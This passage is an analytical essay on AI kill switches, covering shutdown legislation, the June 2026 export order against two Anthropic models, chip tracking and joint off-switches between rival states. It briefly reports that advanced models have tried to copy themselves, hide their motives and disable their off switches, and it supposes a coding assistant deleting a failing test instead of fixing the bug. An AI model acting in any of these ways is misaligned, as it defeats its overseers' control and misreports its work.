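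The British amendment described in the opening section is the closest of these proposals to a true datacenter kill switch, because it would have imposed duties on the operators of the buildings.

| | House bill | California's recommendations | British amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prepare | Companies that earn $500 million or more from a system that took over $100 million of computing | Developers of large AI systems | Datacenter operators |
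| What they must have | The ability to stop, restrict or shut down the system | Verified shutdown procedures and a demonstrated ability to use them | Shutdown equipment and regular exercises |
| When officials may act | After a covered incident | In an emergency, if the company refuses to act | In an AI emergency that poses a catastrophic risk |
| Who gives the order | The secretary of homeland security | State officials | A government minister |
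| Status in early December 2026 | In committee | Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December | The government rejected it in September |

The British government objected that a blocked system would still run elsewhere. Hale (2026) put this bluntly in the headline *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, which continues "created in the US". The objection is sound for an AI agent that attacks British hospitals from a server in Virginia. It is weaker for a system running in Britain, which British officials may be the only ones able to stop. The United States can't make the same objection as easily, because most of the largest datacenters are on its soil.

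The equipment and exercises address a weakness in the American approach. Semafor reports that advanced models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable their off switches. The House bill treats such behaviour as grounds for an order, but the order goes to the company whose controls the system may just have defeated. The bill does not require a second shutdown method that works independently of the first. Colgan and colleagues similarly criticise current policy proposals in general for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

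### Who should decide

Many Americans support some kind of limit on AI development. Frazier and Lisa Klaassen, writing in Lawfare in October, cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. Their doubts about who should be able to order a shutdown matter because an official who can shut down a dangerous system can also shut down a harmless one whose owner has offended the government.

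Opponents raised this fear as soon as Lieu's bill appeared. Charles (2026) warned in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* says that the power becomes a political or commercial weapon if too few people control it, but can't be used in time if too many must agree. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) objects instead that the switch itself is the danger.

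The fear of political misuse is reasonable, since the US government and Anthropic have already fought over this kind of power. Earlier in 2026 the government designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label that the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein called legally dubious in Lawfare. Federal courts have since upheld one version of the designation and found another unconstitutional.

The House bill restricts the secretary more than "on a whim" suggests. The secretary would have to identify a covered incident, consult two other senior officials, choose a proportionate response and explain it to Congress. These limits are weaker than they first appear, because the two officials have no veto and the first appeal goes back to the person who gave the order. The only independent review is by a court, and the bill sets no deadline for its decision.

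The bill also defines an incident very broadly. Its definition of loss of control includes any system that pursues an unintended goal outside testing, even if people can easily restrain it. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test when its user wanted it to fix the bug arguably qualifies. If most companies have such incidents every week, an official who wanted to harass one of them would usually have a pretext. The proportionality requirement should prevent a full shutdown over a deleted test, but the secretary would also judge what is proportionate, at least until a court intervened.

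Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* recommends that lawmakers decide what evidence justifies an order and who may give it, and establish whether anyone has tested the procedure. TechRound suggests that officials document their decisions openly enough to prevent abuse. As a further safeguard, California's recommendations would let the company act first, and the state would step in only if the company refused. That would make political misuse harder, because a company could avoid an order by containing the system itself. It would also cause delay, and a company that has lost control without realising it may insist that nothing is wrong.

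The United States already has a kill switch without these safeguards, which is the best reply to the fear of abuse. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to shut down Anthropic's two newest models. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, Rozenshtein argues that no coherent legal framework governs when the government may do this or by what standard. Lieu cited recent White House restrictions on advanced models and said that the government needed a "clear authority and process".

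A law with defined grounds and a right of appeal would be an improvement, but only if officials had to use it. The House bill amends the Homeland Security Act but leaves export controls unchanged, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could go back to using export controls.

### What these laws would be worth to a rival

These laws threaten companies, so a fine of $20 million a day or a shutdown order addressed to a company in San Francisco can't deter a foreign government. The laws could still affect a rival government's decisions by changing what it expects American companies to do.

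The earlier calculation, in which fear of a rival's project made a state harder to deter, can show how much this might matter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that China would gain 9 from a successful bid for superintelligence, lose 3 if the United States stopped it, and lose 4 if it held back and the United States went ahead. The table shows how China's trust in an American promise changes the result.

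| Chance, in China's view, that the US project continues despite a promise | Expected loss from holding back | Chance of being stopped needed to deter China |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| 45% | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.78 |

A law changes little if it makes the promise only slightly more believable, but one that makes it very believable could help a good deal, because the threat against China's own project would no longer have to be nearly perfect.

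Chinese officials who read the House bill would probably place it nearer the second row than the third. The bill is aimed at AI that disobeys its developer, but a rival government has at least as much to fear from AI that does what its developer wants. Suppose the two governments agreed not to let AI systems take over all AI research, and an American company then did so. If the AI worked as the company intended, there would be no covered incident, so the secretary could not use the emergency power to stop the company.

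The bill would also miss some of the projects that worry a rival most. It would not cover a secret military project, which has no customers or revenue, or a new company that used its best model only for its own research. It would cover a large company with popular products, but whether the requirement extended to the company's unreleased models would depend on how a court read the definitions. A rival wants a dangerous project stopped before it succeeds, so a power designed for released products would do little to reassure it.

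California's proposed cap on AI that designs its successors comes much closer, falling almost where Hendrycks has suggested drawing the red line for deterrence. Lost Coast Outpost reports that developers would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, which would give officials a figure to monitor. But the US Constitution does not let a state make treaties, and California has no authority over a datacenter in Texas. It could order a company to halt a job there, but if the company refused, the state would need help from a court or Texas officials to enforce the order at the datacenter.

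A British-style switch would be the easiest to demonstrate, because operators would already be holding regular exercises that foreign observers could attend. But Britain has few of the largest datacenters, so even a fully convincing British promise would not remove the main source of a rival's fear. The equipment would be far more useful in the United States, but Lieu's bill does not require it.

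Protecting companies from abuse also conflicts with reassuring a rival. A company that can appeal to an independent court may get its system back, perhaps during a crisis that the shutdown was supposed to calm. A foreign government would prefer an order that no American judge could lift, which is what critics of the bill fear. Congress could reduce the conflict by writing the terms of an international agreement into domestic law. Judges would then have a legal reason to uphold an order issued to comply with the agreement, and the company could still challenge an order issued for any other purpose.

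Even so, whoever can order a shutdown can usually lift the order. The House bill requires the company to keep the weights. This helps investigators and a company that wins its appeal, but it also means that a finished model could return to service within hours, so the rival would need to know that the shutdown was continuing. US officials could inspect the site, but the bill exempts the non-public information that companies give them from freedom of information laws and does not provide for sharing any of it with a foreign government.

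Talk of an American kill switch has so far caused more alarm than reassurance abroad. Other governments are wary of Washington's apparent control over the models their citizens use, and in July Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked US diplomats to push back against talk of a kill switch, according to a Reuters report cited by Politico. The United States would have to persuade rivals that it can and will shut down its AI as promised, and persuade its customers that it won't shut down the AI they rely on.

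## A supplier's power to switch off what it has sold

A country that gets its AI from the United States may rent a model, rent computing from a cloud provider or run chips it has bought. An American company can withdraw a model or close a cloud account remotely. Once chips are in a datacenter abroad, the seller can only refuse to send more, unless it built in something like the expiring licences described earlier.

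Most buyers could not respond in kind. Poland has no way to switch off datacenters in Texas, so the threat of a shutdown would give the United States leverage over Poland, much as a gas exporter has leverage over a country with a single pipeline. Mutual deterrence would require each side to fear a shutdown by the other. The supplier risks losing sales and goodwill over years, but the buyer could be without its computing within days.

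The longer the buyer would need to replace what it lost, the more the supplier can demand. Suppose a datacenter earns its owner $500 million a month. If new chips would take two years to arrive, a shutdown would cost the owner up to $12 billion, and it might accept a painful demand to avoid that. If they would take three months, it would lose at most $1.5 billion.

Chips are currently hard to replace because production can't keep up with demand, and CNAS (2026) concluded in May that this scarcity gives the United States greater leverage. Models are much easier to replace. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services give Chinese models a platform to spread. A customer who loses an American model may therefore be able to run a Chinese one in the same datacenter.

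### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The best evidence of how such a cutoff works comes from a case involving AI models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees.

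CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Its older models kept working.

Anthropic described the legal basis only as "national security authorities" and said the letter gave no details of the concern. US export rules have long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which would explain why the order applied to people in San Francisco as well as in Paris. Even so, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026) treats the controls as unprecedented. Egan is a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude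 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

Anthropic and the government gave different accounts of the cause. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The jailbreak Anthropic knew of essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, this technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public and that other companies' models could also find. A senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

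The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after a review of the security concerns and joint work by the company and the government (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

Washington was not trying to coerce another country, and it asked nothing of the foreign customers who lost access. They could only wait for a company and its government to settle their differences. Buyers learned that they might lose access for reasons unrelated to their own behaviour, whereas a threat needs to assure them that they will keep access if they comply. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law, which this was not.

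In July, Secretary of State Rubio asked US diplomats to counter talk of a kill switch, which suggests that foreign governments were uneasy. Friendly countries had particular reason for concern. The order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for British officials, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

The episode also showed that the threat is weaker when a government must cut off its own citizens to punish a foreign buyer, because the buyer knows the government will hesitate. An authority could refuse a chip licence to a single datacenter without affecting anyone at home. That makes a chip switch a more credible threat, and gives foreign buyers more reason to avoid chips that have one.

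### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Chinese regulators cited claims by US experts that someone could use the chips to track users or could disable the chips remotely, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Transformer noted that a US bill on chip tracking seems to have added to Chinese suspicions.

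Nvidia replied the following week with a blog post in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, states that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia called such features a gift to hackers and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the owner shouldn't be driving.

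Nvidia cited the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993, as a historical example. The chip encrypted communications but let the government obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and the government's access undermined users' confidence in it. Nvidia accepted monitoring software that customers choose to use but objected to hardware controls that they can't remove.

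The company had an obvious commercial reason to make these claims, but the security argument has some merit. It applies most directly to chips that obey a stop command, because a thief who learned how to send the command could shut down a hospital's computers. Expiring licences are less exposed, since a thief could use a stolen signing key only to keep chips running. The comparison with Clipper is also limited, since a key that switches off a chip need not let anyone read the data on it.

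Nvidia's denial could not reassure Beijing, because a buyer can't inspect every circuit in a modern chip and a company that had built a secret switch would deny it too. The United States therefore lost some of the trust it would have lost by installing a kill switch, without gaining any ability to turn the chips off.

### Chip tracking in Congress

Some of the Chinese suspicion stems from the Chip Security Act, which has since come close to becoming law. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026, with new requirements for companies to track their chips. The House had not yet voted, but *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the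 measures within days.

Lawmakers had planned since July to attach three chip bills to the defence bill, as Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026) records. Support grew after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced hostile questions in Congress about the smuggling of chips to China. Besides the Chip Security Act, the package contains:

- the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months;
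- the MATCH Act, which would press allied countries to tighten their own limits on selling China the machines that make chips.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the legislation would also make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips. The licence would be a legal permission and would not use cryptography. If officials could also revoke it, it would be the nearest thing in the package to a kill switch, because a cloud provider that obeyed US law would then have to close the customer's account.

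The tracking requirement is milder. Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version a House committee passed in March. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported chips have some way to verify whether anyone has diverted them. Periodic audits could be enough. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors make surprise visits.

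The CAIS Action Fund supports the bill and says that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the sentence the group quotes only bars reading the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A company could still build one voluntarily, and a later Congress could still require one, as a suspicious foreign buyer would probably notice.

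Industry has also been inconsistent about whether tracking is feasible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report.

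CSET researchers examined five methods of tracking AI chips: physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise. The team judged only physical inspections and ping-based location checks, the timing method described earlier, to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

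The researchers still see serious limitations in the ping method and recommend supplementing it with inspections. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. This could deter some smuggling, but Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much.

Tracking can reveal that a buyer has broken the rules, but a government that wants leverage also needs a way to punish the buyer, such as prosecution or a refusal to sell it more chips. When chips are scarce, that refusal is a substantial threat by itself, and it requires no change to the hardware.

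### Why a visible switch drives buyers away

A kill switch can deter only buyers who know about it, and knowing about it gives them a reason to shop elsewhere. According to the CSIS analysis, companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel would benefit if buyers came to associate US chips with built-in enforcement, even if those companies' products were no better. In DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents technology companies, makes the same prediction about tracking alone. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, calls remote disabling "an enormous transfer of power to one actor: America" and doubts that other countries would allow it.

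Hiding the switch would protect sales for a while. US authorities have already secretly placed location trackers in some chip shipments to catch smugglers, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A hidden tracker can help investigators find smuggled chips, but it could not have discouraged anyone from smuggling until the press reported it.

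A supplier could keep a switch secret for years and reveal it in a crisis by shutting down one datacenter and threatening the rest. The threat might work, because the buyer could not replace its chips quickly. But it would come too late to prevent whatever had caused the crisis, so it would be compellence rather than deterrence. Every other customer would then wonder what else was in its American hardware, including customers the United States had never considered threatening.

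A buyer may still knowingly accept a switch if it gets something in return. CNAS (2024) recommended that the Commerce Department define a set of security features and exempt chips that have them from new export restrictions. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a similar bargain, with tighter limits on chips that are easy to smuggle or misuse. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks alone would let American companies export more.

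Whether a buyer should accept a switch depends on how good the alternatives are and how much a shutdown would cost. Suppose a country can buy American chips with a switch, whose work is worth $10 billion a year, or another supplier's chips, which cost the same but do only 70% as much work. Avoiding the switch would cost the country $3 billion a year. If a shutdown would cost it $20 billion, it should still buy American if it thinks the yearly chance of a shutdown is below 15% (3/20). A limited switch that spared banks, hospitals and other agreed uses might reduce the cost of a shutdown to $5 billion. The table shows the highest yearly chance of a shutdown that the buyer should accept.

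| Work that the other chips can do | Full switch (a shutdown costs $20 billion) | Limited switch (a shutdown costs $5 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15% | 60% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 10% |

The limited switch is much easier to sell but poses only a quarter of the threat. As other suppliers improve, the buyer tolerates less risk under either design. A supplier that wants to keep its customers and its leverage therefore has to stay well ahead technically and persuade buyers that it will use the switch rarely and only for stated reasons. The June order made buyers harder to persuade.

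### An ally, a Gulf state and China

A close ally such as Britain would probably tolerate a limited switch, since it has few comparable alternatives and does not expect to become a target. But the United States would gain little from it, because there is not much it needs to deter Britain from doing. It might be more tempted to use the switch for compellence, for example to make the Netherlands stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The Dutch could respond by withholding the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, which only their company ASML makes, but this would hurt the United States much more slowly than a shutdown would hurt the Dutch. An ally might also ask for a share of the signing power, so that nobody could cut off its chips without its consent.

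Accepting a foreign off-switch in return for chips is a better bargain for a Gulf state. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates have no advanced chip industry, and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to remove Chinese equipment from its systems so that it could work with American partners. Giving up equipment is a smaller concession than accepting a foreign off-switch, but it shows that a buyer in this position will make concessions to get American technology.

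Washington would also ask fairly little of such a buyer, mainly that it not pass chips to China or let the Chinese military use them remotely. The host would gain something from breaking those rules, but far less than a state would gain from superintelligence, so even a moderate threat could outweigh that gain. In the earlier calculation, this means G is small and S is large. A switch would also make the chips useless to a host government that seized the campus.

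The main obstacle to using the switch is that American companies would own or rent much of the computing on a Gulf campus. A shutdown would hit their customers as well as the host's, and the companies would lobby against it. A Gulf government could reasonably conclude that Washington would use the switch only over something serious, such as a seizure, and would let small violations pass. Threatening to switch off only part of the campus would be more believable.

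China is the buyer the United States most wants to deter and the one least likely to accept a switch. It already limits its dependence on American chips. According to a Reuters report cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026), about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had let in some but not approved large-scale imports. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, those chips could together complete the hypothetical training run from the earlier sections in about three days. Beijing withheld approval even though Nvidia says the chips contain no switch.

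Beijing can build up its own chip industry by rationing imports, either approving them selectively or making companies buy Chinese chips as a condition of approval, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The US bills give Beijing another argument for doing so. When senators moved in July to add the bills to the defence bill, Beijing denounced the curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

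Chinese companies might still buy chips with a switch because they need computing power. Several large internet companies have each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Beijing could allow such chips for shopping and video services while reserving Chinese chips for any project it thought the United States might want to stop. An American shutdown would then cost Chinese companies a lot of money without stopping those projects. The United States could threaten only punishment, and that threat would weaken as Chinese chips improved.

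## Switches that rival states hold over each other

A supplier that wants a buyer to accept a kill switch can offer little in return except chips. Two rival states can offer more, because each can give the other the power to stop its AI datacenters. Beijing might consider letting Washington switch off computers in Guizhou if Beijing could switch off computers in Texas, but it has no reason to agree otherwise.

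The leading country's main reason to accept such a switch is fear of attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest consider a United States that seems about to acquire AI far ahead of anyone else's. Its adversaries might expect it to use that AI to threaten their survival and might attack first, even at some risk of nuclear war. The United States could lower the risk of attack by giving up the ability to threaten them in this way, which it may never have wanted to do. It made similar choices during the Cold War, when it sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the standoff stable at the expense of its ability to win a nuclear war.

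Governments are far from agreeing to such an arrangement. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would give up so much sovereignty today. The US and Chinese governments have begun talks on AI risk, but *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advises them to limit themselves to a modest exchange of technical practices and avoid anything like an arms-control deal.

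### Threats, promises and hostages

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "one more step and I shoot" deters only if it comes with an unspoken promise not to shoot someone who stops. A very powerful state can easily make the threat but has trouble making the promise believable, because its victims could do little if it broke its word. A state may therefore gain influence over an adversary by limiting its own options, as Schelling had argued in an earlier book, *The Strategy of Conflict*.

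Kings who made peace sometimes exchanged sons as hostages, so that neither could restart the war without endangering his own child. Hostages did not always secure an agreement. Emperor Charles V captured Francis I of France in 1525 and released him the next year in return for a promise to give up Burgundy, with the king's two eldest sons as security. Francis renounced the treaty within months, and the boys stayed in Spain until 1530. Burgundy was evidently worth more to him than their freedom, and he may have doubted that Charles would harm them. A government that relies on a switch over a rival's datacenters could likewise overestimate how much the rival values them or fears that the switch will be used.

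### Stopping a project or punishing a broken promise

A rival that can switch off a datacenter during training deters by denial, because it can stop the project before a powerful AI exists. If the switch is meant to punish a broken promise, the rival uses it only after the builder has its AI and has used it against someone, so the shutdown has to take away more than the builder gained.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. One preserves the balance of power by keeping any state from getting far ahead in AI. The other protects only other countries' sovereignty, so the leader may get as far ahead as it can, as long as it doesn't use its lead to threaten others, for instance by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Governments would disagree about which kind they want.

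The leader would much prefer to promise respect for sovereignty, because it would keep nearly all the benefits of its AI. The lagging country has good reason to refuse, because it may be too weak to object by the time the leader's AI invents a weapon that nobody foresaw. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect lagging states to bargain early, while their armies and economies still give them leverage, and to press for a say over AI development itself.

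### A joint off-switch

*Superintelligence Strategy* mentions joint off-switches but does not design one. In Aarne and Petrie's simplest version, each bloc of states can disable much of the others' AI computing through operating licences. They describe the signing procedure for updates to a shared set of rules, and it would work in much the same way for licences. Each chip would hold the public keys of several states instead of a single authority's. A state that objected to a rival's actions would withhold its signature, and any chips that needed it would stop when their current licences ran out.

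The participants, for example the United States, China and a European bloc, would have to choose how many signatures a licence needs.

| Signatures needed | Who can stop the chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Any one of them | One participant can hold the others to ransom |
| Any two | Any two together | Two can combine against the third |
| Any one | Only all three together | Each can go on licensing its own chips |

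Only the strictest rule, which requires every participant to sign, gives each one a switch over its rivals' chips. But if China secretly learned to unlock its own chips, it could refuse to sign, and everyone else's chips would stop while its own kept running.

Aarne and Petrie propose letting a majority extend the current rules when the participants can't agree on an update. This would prevent any single state from shutting everything down, but it would also remove each state's veto over the computing. Some states could also agree to tighter rules in public while secretly signing an extension of the old ones for a few hidden datacenters. The signing devices could number every approval in sequence, which would make it hard to issue two conflicting ones.

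States could instead keep the veto and limit what it stops. If a signature was missing, chips used for AI research would lock, while chips that serve hospitals and businesses could still do work on a permitted list. Each participant could then use the veto without wrecking the others' economies. Early versions of the hardware probably could not enforce this distinction. A narrower veto could cover only training runs that go beyond anything done before. Petrie and colleagues suggest a similar rule, under which large new runs would need several states' approval.

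Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use the veto often. It is meant to give a lagging country bargaining power to ask the leader to slow down or share its technology. They call this a less explosive version of MAIM, the standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. The veto would often be a tool of compellence more than deterrence.

Would the participants stay in? Aarne and Petrie estimate that two blocs would have enough reason to if three things were true. Neither values winning the AI race at more than about 1.5 times the present balance of power. Leaving first gives at most a 75% chance of winning. And both see at least a 10% risk of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race. A simplified version of the calculation counts the present balance as 1 and both defeat and catastrophe as 0. If x is the chance of catastrophe, leaving first is worth

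0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − x),

which is less than 1 when x is above about 11%.

The weak point is the 75%, because a state that has secretly broken the locks on its own chips could build up a lead while its rivals were still trying to unlock theirs. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement with inspections and no locks could be more stable, since each side could resume work as soon as it caught the other cheating. The locks look better if a few hours of cheating would be enough to win, which Aarne and Petrie did not find plausible in 2025.

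### Compute escrow in foreign territory

In ordinary escrow, a third party holds money until both sides have kept a bargain. Money is awkward between rival states because somebody has to decide when to return it, and a government planning to break its promise could wait for the repayment and then attack. Patell and Guest prefer AI chips because the owner can keep using them remotely, so the arrangement never has to end. They also consider returning the assets a fixed time after the owner's AI reaches a certain level of ability, which would give rivals a period of relative safety to catch up or negotiate.

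The most detailed plan of this kind is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario and recommendation from the AI Futures Project. Semafor describes the project as a research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the plan, the United States and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence, and each makes its computing easy for the other to destroy.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes an arrangement in which the United States puts nearly all its datacenters in Mongolia and China puts its datacenters in Canada. The chips in Mongolia need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep running, and the chips in Canada need messages from the United States. If China finds that the United States has broken the deal, it stops sending messages and destroys the buildings in Mongolia. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction. *Five counterintuitive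 insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, argues for preparing this arrangement before any dispute, because the two countries would find it harder to control each other's computing after the deal had broken down.

The messages are operating licences that the rival controls, and it would stop a datacenter mainly by withholding them. Locating the datacenter within range of the rival's missiles provides a second method in case the first fails. American engineers might get the chips to run without Chinese messages, but they could not move a datacenter out of reach of Chinese missiles.

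Forethought mainly worries that the holder of the switch would not use it. Suppose the United States secretly begins an intelligence recursion, and China finds out. China can destroy the American datacenters and expect to lose its own in Canada, or it can keep its datacenters and join the race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects that each side can destroy the other's computing only if it is willing to be destroyed in turn. The fear of retaliation that keeps a nuclear power from attacking would, in this plan, keep a state from enforcing the deal.

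The exchange would also leave China relatively weaker. By 2040 in the plan, the United States has 35% of the world's active computing and China has 20%. Both also store older chips beyond the other's reach, and the United States has 80% of this stored computing while China has 8%. Mutual destruction would therefore cut China's computing from more than half of America's to a tenth. China would go through with it only if it was convinced that the American project endangered everyone, for instance through loss of control. Forethought points out that presidents change and that public support for a pause may fade.

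Withholding messages for a week would be easier for China than bombing. The threat is also more believable, because even if the United States did the same in return, both countries could restart their datacenters afterwards. But Forethought argues that China would have to destroy more than datacenters. A country with working chip factories and a large robot workforce could rebuild quickly, so the plan also exposes those to attack. By then, the factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy, and the companies that owned them would lobby hard against their destruction.

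Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats the host countries, Canada and Mongolia, as convenient locations when both are sovereign states with their own interests. Mongolia might reasonably want something in return for hosting a target. A third AI power would also complicate the plan. If Europe's datacenters were divided between places near the United States and places near China, the United States could destroy only some of them and would have to trust China to destroy the rest.

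### Automatic degradation

A government might hesitate to use a switch, so one option is to make the switch automatic. Patell and Guest give the example of a kill switch that would cut power to crucial US military datacenters if the United States carried out a first strike. They define a first strike as an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation, with or without nuclear weapons. The mechanism would need sensors to detect the strike, a rule for deciding whether the evidence is good enough, and a device to cut the power.

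Military sites are likely to have backup generators, so the device would have to cut off both those and the grid. It could lock the datacenters for a fixed time, unlock them gradually or destroy them. The same principle could apply to the AI systems themselves, weapons or financial infrastructure. Patell and Guest compare the arrangement to an escrow in which the mechanism is the third party.

They add that a cruder switch may already exist. In 2024 US agencies reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had kept access to American critical infrastructure. Someone with such access might be able to cut a datacenter's power manually, at least until American engineers shut them out.

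The choice of datacenters matters more than the example suggests. A country that has just disarmed its only serious rival might manage without some of its military computing for a year. But if the attack itself depended on those datacenters, for instance to coordinate missiles and drones over several hours, losing them in the first minutes could make it fail. The switch would then deter mainly by denial, even though it acts only after the promise is broken.

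Patell and Guest leave open whether anyone should be able to cancel the punishment. A state with overwhelming power could probably force a cancellation, but without a way to cancel, a false alarm could disable a country's defences and nobody could intervene.

### How large the penalty has to be

Patell and Guest use a small game to work out when a penalty makes a promise believable. State A is on course for a decisive strategic advantage, and State B fears it. A is either restrained, meaning that it has no wish to use its advantage against B, or aggressive. Only A knows which. The game has three steps:

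1. A chooses a penalty, m, that it will suffer if it breaks its promise.
2. B sees the penalty and decides whether to attack. A war costs each side c.
3. If B has held back, A obtains its advantage and decides whether to use it. An aggressive A gains V from dominance but pays the penalty, so it ends up with V − m. If A keeps its promise, both sides get zero.

B's worst outcome is to hold back and then be dominated, which is worse for it than war.

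The solution starts from the last step. An aggressive A breaks its promise if V − m is more than zero. With V = 10 and m = 4, breaking the promise is worth 6 and keeping it is worth nothing, so the promise fails. With a penalty of 10 or more, even an aggressive A does at least as well by keeping its word, and B has no reason to attack. The condition is

m ≥ V.

If the switch might also stop the attack, a smaller penalty is enough to deter A. If the chance of stopping it is q, and A suffers the penalty m either way, the condition becomes m ≥ (1 − q) × V. With V still at 10, a penalty of 4 is just enough if q is 60%. This extension of the model is a reason to put the switch on something the attack depends on.

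In the basic model, B can't learn A's intentions from its willingness to accept a penalty. Suppose that only a restrained A accepted the penalty of 4, so B attacked whenever A refused. An aggressive A that refused would get a war, worth −c. If it accepted, B would leave it alone, and it would later collect 6. An aggressive A therefore always accepts, so B learns nothing from the acceptance. A large penalty works by changing what an aggressive A does, and B never learns whether A was aggressive.

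Spending money in advance to show goodwill works no better, because an aggressive state gains more from avoiding an attack than a restrained one does and will therefore pay at least as much to look harmless.

Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive A may fear that B could catch up if A leaves its advantage unused. If r measures how bad that danger is for A, A would choose war over accepting the penalty when r is at least c and m is at least V + c. With V = 10 and c = 5, the penalty would have to be 15 or more, and the danger of B catching up would have to be at least as bad for A as a war. B would then learn that A was aggressive, but only because A had refused the penalty and B had attacked.

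### Rivals who doubt that dominance is possible

The basic game assumes that A will certainly gain its advantage. A real government would be unsure whether AI can give anyone such power, whether the United States would get it first, and whether the United States would use it to threaten others. Patell and Guest think these doubts make restraint much easier to demonstrate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that domination would do B 100 units of harm and a war would do it 20. B should attack only if it sees more than a 20% chance of being dominated. It puts the chance that such dominance is possible at 50%, the chance that the United States gets there first at 60%, and the chance that the United States would then use it against B at 80%. The product is 24%, so B attacks. If American promises and penalties reduce the last figure to 50%, the product falls to 15% and B holds back, although it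 still thinks the United States is as likely as not to abuse its power.

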